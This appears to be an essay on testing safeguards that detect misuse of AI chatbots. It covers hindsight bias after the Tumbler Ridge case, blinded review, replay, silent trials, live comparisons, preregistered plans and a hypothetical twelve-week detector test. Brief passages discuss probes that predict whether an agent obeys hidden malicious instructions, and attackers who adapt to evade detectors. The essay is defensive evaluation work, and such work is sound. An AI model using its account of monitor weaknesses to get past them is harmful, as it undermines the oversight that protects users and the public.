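After an incident, a developer often changes its rules and announces that the new ones would have caught it. This is weak evidence, because people who know the case can write a rule to match it. Suppose a team considers 20 rules, each of which independently selects 10% of flagged accounts for reasons unrelated to violence. The probability that at least one of them selects the account in question is

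1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

The team could then adopt that rule and truthfully say it would have caught the attacker. Choosing a rule this way is the same mistake as choosing a threshold on the test data, except that the test set has only one case.

A fair test freezes the new rule and applies it to other incidents, which its authors didn't use, and to ordinary traffic from the same period. In this invented example, a developer compares two referral rules:

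| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The incident that prompted the change | Not referred | Referred |
| 20 flagged accounts of other attackers | 4 referred | 6 referred |
| 10,000 other flagged accounts | 30 referred | 900 referred |

The lower rows show that the new rule finds two more attackers out of 20 but also refers 870 more harmless people. The top row alone makes the rule look like a clear success. The developer might still prefer the new rule, but would now know about the extra referrals. If the change also affects which accounts the detector flags, the test has to include unflagged traffic too.

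O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account is a claim of this kind, though the timing makes it harder to judge. A rule that OpenAI adopted before the attack can't have been written to fit it. However, she credited the "enhanced" protocol partly to continued learning, and the people who decided the account met it already knew what the user had done. Her letter doesn't give the number of other accounts that OpenAI would refer under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised to strengthen the criteria further "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy", and any later version will need testing on other cases.

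If OpenAI did loosen its criteria before February 2026, it could also have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary didn't mention such a review. Reviewing the June account again in late 2025 would have been a new decision under a new rule, made without knowledge of the attack. A developer can do this whenever it changes its criteria, without having to predict which user is dangerous.

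### Blinded review

A developer can reduce hindsight by mixing the case with similar ones and hiding how all of them ended. For the June 2025 decision, a blinded review could work like this:

1. Collect 49 other accounts that the same system flagged in the same month and that reached human review. The organisers choose them without looking at what the users did later.
2. Cut off all 50 records at the moment of the original decision. Remove names, later status changes and anything from a second account.
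3. Give the records in random order to reviewers who had no part in the original decision and don't know which case prompted the review.
4. Have each reviewer first apply the referral rule of the time, then state what they would have done without it.
5. Reveal the outcomes only after the organisers have stored all the answers.

Reviewers need to judge the other 49 cases too, because those judgments show whether the attacker's account stood out. Suppose 16 of 20 reviewers would refer the attacker's account. If they would also refer 40 of the other 49, the attacker didn't stand out, and these reviewers think the developer's general threshold was too high. If they would refer only three of the others, that is good evidence that the original decision missed an unusually strong warning. Separating the two questions in step 4 also shows whether the reviewers object to the rule or to how the developer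 applied it.

The organisers can measure the bias directly by telling a second, randomly chosen group of reviewers which user became an attacker. The difference between the two groups' referral rates for that account is the effect of knowing the outcome. This would be the missing experiment on AI conversations, and it would take little extra work.

A famous case is difficult to disguise. Anyone who has followed the Tumbler Ridge news might recognise a conversation about a mall, and the release of the logs will make this more likely. The organisers can change places and other details that don't affect the risk, ask reviewers afterwards whether they recognised anyone, and analyse those answers separately. They could also use a language model whose training ended before the attack, which can't have learned about it from news reports. Its judgement might differ from OpenAI staff's, so it would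 be useful for checking the human reviewers' judgements but couldn't replace them.

Future cases will be easier to review if developers store the evidence, the rule in force and each reviewer's reasons at the time of the decision. Notes from June 2025 can show what employees thought before the attack, but what they recall in court more than a year later may include what they have learned since.

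## What would count as an honest test of a live safeguard?

Notes made at the time of a decision help reviewers judge that case fairly. To find out how well a detector works in general, a developer has to test it on ordinary traffic, using only the information available at each moment. The protocol proposed below combines practices from medicine, fraud detection and software engineering. No published test of a misuse detector appears to follow all of it.

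It has three grades of evidence:

| Grade | What the developer does | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs a frozen detector over recorded traffic in order and releases each label on the date it arrived | Alarms, delays and reviewers' workload on past traffic | How users would have reacted to a block |
| Silent deployment | Runs the detector on live traffic and records its alarms without acting on them | Whether it works on current traffic with the inputs the live system supplies | Whether acting on the alarms reduces harm |
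| Live comparison | Acts on the alarms for some accounts and not for others | The effect on harm and on honest users | How long the effect will last once attackers adapt |

### Replay

A replay is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, so the developer runs it first. The developer freezes the detector, its preprocessing and its threshold. If the detector retrains while deployed, the developer instead freezes the retraining schedule and follows the predict-first, train-later procedure from card fraud detection.

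The main limit of a replay is that recorded users can't respond to the detector. If it raises an alarm at turn 5 of the payroll conversation, the recording still continues unchanged to turn 8. A real user might have given up, rephrased the request or opened another account. A replay can therefore count the alarms that came in time, but it can't measure how much harm they would have prevented.

A better replay result doesn't guarantee a better live system either. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out when a company could release changes to a language-model product without a live experiment. The company would need offline and live results for many past changes, showing that offline gains predict gains with real users. In 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, the relationship was so weak that Schultzberg's example rule required a live test for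 every change. None of these changes was to a safeguard, so the result is a reason for caution but can't be used to estimate how well replays predict a safeguard's live performance.

### Silent trials

Hospitals call a silent deployment a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded its predictions on 523 new kidney scans without showing them to the doctors. The AUROC on these scans was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the threshold set beforehand, the model flagged every kidney.

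The new patients were younger and more of them had trouble with the right kidney, but giving the model this information hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When Kwong and colleagues saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

They had found this repair by studying the silent data, so the 0.84 wasn't independent evidence. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans, in which the AUROC was 0.92. The threshold was still off. They had aimed for 90% recall, but the model caught 99% of the obstructed kidneys and falsely flagged 48% of the others.

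A replay could easily have missed the format problem, because the archive held the old kind of file. A misuse detector could have a similar fault if it receives raw text when live but the logs store a cleaned-up version of each message.

Other silent trials have found smaller changes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Its F1 for current side effects was 0.92 on old notes and 0.72 during three months of silent use on 884 new ones. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because the first also averages in how well the system recognised notes without a current side effect.

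*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies and finds that strong early results often failed to hold up in later tests. The review also includes a model whose performance stayed stable as conditions changed, so performance doesn't always drop.

Silent deployment can also measure how much computing a safeguard uses. In the month-long silent deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, the lightweight probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and that share largely determines the system's computing needs. A developer still needs labels to measure recall.

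### What the medical guidelines cover

Medicine has reporting guidelines for the stages before and after a silent trial. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, which roughly correspond to replay. DECIDE-AI covers early live use. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, a plan for testing a tool that predicts opioid risk, assigns DECIDE-AI to small pilots that assess usability, feasibility and early signs of benefit. CONSORT-AI covers the large randomised trials that come later.

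Silent trials of medical AI have no formal guideline, according to Adelaide University's press release *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The international review it summarises found huge variation in how researchers ran these trials and what they measured, and some of the measures weren't clinically useful. An international group called CANAIRI is now developing guidance.

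A developer can borrow the sequence from medicine, but reporting guidelines mainly make a test's weaknesses visible. A study could fully describe a shuffled split and still estimate live performance poorly.

### Live use with a comparison group

McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, took one model from old data to live use. The model predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment in Zurich. Its AUROC was 0.65 on a random split and 0.61 in a 13-month silent test of 5,882 appointments. Staff then phoned 274 high-risk patients to remind them. Of those patients, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of 460 high-risk patients who got no call.

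The model could identify patients at higher risk, but the calls made no measurable difference. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since its estimate of the effect could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. It was also only partly randomised, because on days without calls all high-risk patients went into the comparison group.

Patients who answered a reminder call missed fewer appointments (18.4%) than those who didn't (26.7%). This is weak evidence that the reminders worked, because people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. A developer would face the same problem when comparing users who stopped after a warning with users who ignored it.

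The developer of a misuse detector can randomly assign accounts to two groups and run the detector on both. An alarm blocks the conversation in one group and only sends it to a reviewer in the other. The developer needs to compare only the accounts that set off an alarm, which helps because nearly all the others are harmless and would add little information. Outcomes could include how often harmful help is completed, how many appeals succeed and how many honest users leave.

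Blocked attackers may open new accounts, and some of these will end up in the group without blocking. This would make blocking look more effective than it is, because the harm has only moved to that group. It would also break the assumption, stated by Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome. Linking accounts that probably belong to the same person before assigning groups would reduce the problem but not remove it.

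If a permanent comparison group is unacceptable, the developer can introduce the detector in stages, for example to 1%, then 10%, then all accounts, and compare accounts that have it with accounts that don't have it yet. Accounts should receive it in random order, because if free accounts come first, the comparison mixes the detector's effect with the difference between free and paying users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix releases software in a similar way and continuously checks the results for signs of trouble.

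Live tests also measure what staff do with the alarms. In the last phase of the study by Gallifant and colleagues, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions. With suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and agreement between reviewers rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some answers became more accurate, but overall accuracy in grading severity didn't change significantly. Reviewers who see the same suggestion will tend to agree even when it is wrong, so people who label data for a test shouldn't know the detector's output.

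### Committing to the analysis beforehand

After a test, a team can usually find some measure, period or group of users for which the detector did well, so the team should write a dated plan before the test begins. The plan should fix the detector version, the threshold, the usage policy, the unit of scoring, the main measures, the waiting period for labels, the review sample and the result that counts as a pass.

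*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how such commitments can change a conclusion. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. On one benchmark, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases at a threshold set beforehand to give 5% false alarms. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

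Gao had also decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases. It had 38, so Gao labelled the number insufficient. Another benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to set even a 10% threshold at the chosen confidence level. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not present the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

A team can change its plan if it discloses the change. Gao later corrected how the test treated scores exactly equal to the threshold, and reported that this changed no decisions. A team can also explore the results afterwards, as long as the report separates those findings from those from the planned analysis.

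A silent trial can be used to choose a threshold or to test one. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary introducing CANAIRI, lists choosing thresholds among the purposes of a silent trial. That is reasonable, but the team then needs a new period to test the threshold, just as Kwong and colleagues needed a second trial to test their repair.

Developers who worry that publishing a plan would help attackers can instead publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and show the plan to an auditor later.

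### Checking results before the test ends

People running a twelve-week test will want to check it every week. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is only reliable for a sample size chosen beforehand. If a team runs a separate test at the 5% level on each week's data, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with a probability of 95%, all contain the true value, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One version by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, which is an approximation for large samples, gives this interval after t cases:

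average ± 1.7 × s × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)) / t],

where s is the standard deviation of the results and α is the permitted probability of error, here 0.05. The table shows the margins for a detector that has caught 80% of planted misuse cases:

| Planted cases | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±16.0 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±8.1 points |
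| 1,600 | ±2.0 points | ±4.1 points |

The intervals are about twice as wide, so an evaluator who wants to look at the results at any time needs roughly four times as many cases for the same precision. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simpler formula that doesn't rely on large samples, but its margin after 100 cases would be ±26 points.

If performance changes during the test, a related formula by Waudby-Smith and colleagues covers the average so far, not the current value. A detector that caught 90% of cases for ten weeks and 40% in the last two would still average 82%, so the team also needs weekly results.

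Similar methods work for monitoring after the test. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies them to monthly checks of credit-risk models. At a 5% error level, the checks raise a false alarm at most once every 20 months on average, provided the model's assumptions hold.

### The record to keep

Later reviewers can only check a test if the developer stored the following at the time:

- Versions. The record includes the dates of every version of the detector, the underlying model, the threshold and the usage policy.
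- Inputs. For each field, the record has the time at which the live detector could first use it.
- Labels. Each has the date, the reviewer, the policy version and what the reviewer had read.
- Review sample. The developer keeps the sampling rule, the random seed and each conversation's probability of review.
- Results. Alarms, correct alarms and known misses appear for each week or month, with their uncertainty.

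The review probabilities make it possible to combine human and automated labels. Suppose a language model judges every conversation and people check a random sample. Following *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), the share of misuse can then be estimated as

average model verdict + average of (human verdict − model verdict),

where the second average gives each checked conversation a weight based on its probability of review. The human sample corrects the model's errors on average, but as with any random review, the estimate can be very uncertain when misuse is rare.

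Results by period should include the false positive rate at the threshold used in deployment, not only AUROC. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical systems after deployment. In two of them, AUROC stayed close to its original value while the predicted probabilities became inaccurate, which can change how many cases cross a threshold.

### A twelve-week test

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know whether a new detector is good enough to block conversations automatically. The developer's chatbot handles a million conversations a week, and an older safeguard stays on throughout.

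Before week 1, the team freezes the detector and writes the test plan. The detector passes if its false positive rate is at most 0.15% in every test week and it catches at least half of all misuse before the harm is complete.

In weeks 1 and 2, the team collects 20,000 apparently benign conversations for calibration, each from a different user. Reviewers read the 100 with the highest scores and replace two that turn out to be misuse. The team then uses the rank rule to set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 0.1%, which is the 20th-highest score.

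In weeks 3 to 8, the detector runs silently. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and 2,000 unflagged ones a week. Half of the unflagged conversations come from the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold, and half from all the others. Flagged and unflagged conversations are mixed in one queue, with scores hidden. Reviewers read one turn at a time and mark the onset and the moment the harm was complete. An alarm is correct if it came at or after the onset. At two minutes per conversation, the review takes about 680 hours over the six weeks, or three to four people working full time.

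| Week | Alarms | Correct alarms | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,060 | 70 | 990 | 0.099% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 1,095 | 75 | 1,020 | 0.102% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 1,030 | 68 | 962 | 0.096% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 2,110 | 74 | 2,036 | 0.204% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,950 | 71 | 1,879 | 0.188% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 1,172 | 72 | 1,100 | 0.110% | 6.1% |
| All | 8,417 | 430 | 7,987 | 0.133% | 5.1% |

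If false alarms are independent, each weekly false positive rate is accurate to within 0.01 percentage points, so chance can't explain the jump in week 6. A bank has started a fraud-awareness campaign, and many people are asking the chatbot for examples of scam messages. A team member suggests leaving out weeks 6 and 7, which would lower the overall rate to 0.102%. The plan doesn't allow this for the main result, so the report gives 0.133% and mentions the lower figure separately, as an analysis the team thought of afterwards.

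In weeks 9 to 12, the team waits for late labels. It counts only those that arrive within four weeks of a conversation, so every test week has the same waiting period. Estimated recall falls as evidence comes in:

| Evidence included | Missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Labels available at the end of week 8 | 9 | 98% |
| All labels that arrived within four weeks | 52 | 89% |
| These labels and the review of unflagged traffic | 132 | 77% |

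The last row includes eight unreported cases that reviewers found just below the threshold. They read one in ten of the conversations in that range, so the eight cases represent about 80. They found none in a sample of 6,000 conversations from the rest of the traffic, but with a sample of that size, there could still be nearly 3,000 further cases. Recall could therefore be as low as about 12%.

The team also planted 20 misuse cases a week and excluded them from the other figures. The detector caught 96 of the 120, or 80%. Because the team checked this figure every week, it reports the confidence sequence, which runs from 65% to 95%.

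Of the 430 correct alarms, 318 came before the harm was complete. Those 318 alarms covered 57% of the estimated misuse. In another 35 misuse conversations, the older safeguard intervened before the new detector had raised an alarm. The report lists these conversations as unknown and leaves them out of the recall estimate.

The detector fails because of weeks 6 and 7. It met the condition on timely alarms, but the 57% depends on the same uncertain estimate of missed cases, so this is a weak pass. A better plan would also have required a minimum result on the planted cases. The developer can use the detector to select conversations for human review while the team adds harmless questions about scams to the training data. The next version needs a new threshold and new test weeks. If it passes, the developer can begin a live comparison.

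### Rare misuse makes the results noisy

Critics of date-ordered tests can point to the 12% in this example. Even with six million conversations and 680 hours of reading, the test left recall on real misuse very uncertain. Estimating a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 independent misuse cases, chosen without regard to whether the detector flagged them. A kind of misuse that happens ten times a year would produce two or three cases in twelve weeks.

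The objection holds for such misuse, and developers have to rely mainly on planted cases and expert attacks. The objection still doesn't justify going back to a shuffled split, which could give a narrower interval, but probably one centered on an inflated estimate. The objection is much weaker for false positives, because benign traffic is plentiful.

### Attackers adapt

During a silent deployment, attackers get no sign that the new detector exists, so they have no reason to change their methods. The same is true of most replays. In the study by Piet and colleagues, the people who wrote the jailbreaks weren't trying to get past the detector that the researchers later built, so a deployed detector might lose recall faster than theirs did.

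No test before launch can measure recall against people who have learned what the detector blocks. A live comparison can capture some of their reaction if it runs long enough. Testers can also adapt. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a method that lets auditors choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any time, while keeping the risk of a false conclusion within a chosen limit. Such an audit can show that a weakness exists but, like other expert attacks, doesn't measure recall.

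### The policy changes during the test

Suppose the developer bans fake payroll notices in week 5, even for security training. Labels from weeks 4 and 6 then follow different rules. Reviewers should judge each conversation by the policy in force at the time, and the report should give separate results for the two periods. Reviewers can also label a random sample under both policies to estimate how much of any change in performance comes from the new rule.

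This works when the policy changes only occasionally. If it changes every two weeks, each period may contain too little misuse to measure recall. The developer can then report false alarms and results on planted cases for each version, but it shouldn't combine the versions into one recall figure.

### Silence may allow harm

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent testing in medicine complicates informed consent, because some patients may not benefit from a warning their doctors could have acted on. An AI developer may likewise record an alarm about a planned attack during a silent test without acting on it.

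Leaving existing safeguards on reduces this risk, since users are no less protected than before the test. But if the new detector reveals a serious threat, the developer has information it didn't have before, and for threats to life and help with weapons, the objection succeeds. Those alarms should go to a response team at once, even if this ends the conversation and the developer can't observe what would have happened next. The developer can report them separately and keep the silent test for less severe misuse, such as spam.

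### Privacy limits outside checking

Outsiders can confirm that the plan came before the results, choose the random seed for the review sample and recalculate every rate from stored scores and labels, all without reading any conversations. *SIEVE* (2025) proposes a similar machine-readable record for certifying datasets of computer code. The record contains the number of items checked, the violations found, the current interval and the decision, and a third party can replay it.

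None of this shows that the labels are right, because the arithmetic would be correct even if reviewers had labeled a phishing conversation harmless. To check the labels, someone independent has to read at least a sample of the conversations, perhaps on the developer's premises and with names removed. No one can do this for customers whose data the developer doesn't keep. The detector can still score their conversations as they happen and store only the scores. Those scores are enough to measure how often it raises alarms, but no one can measure how often it is right without the conversations themselves.
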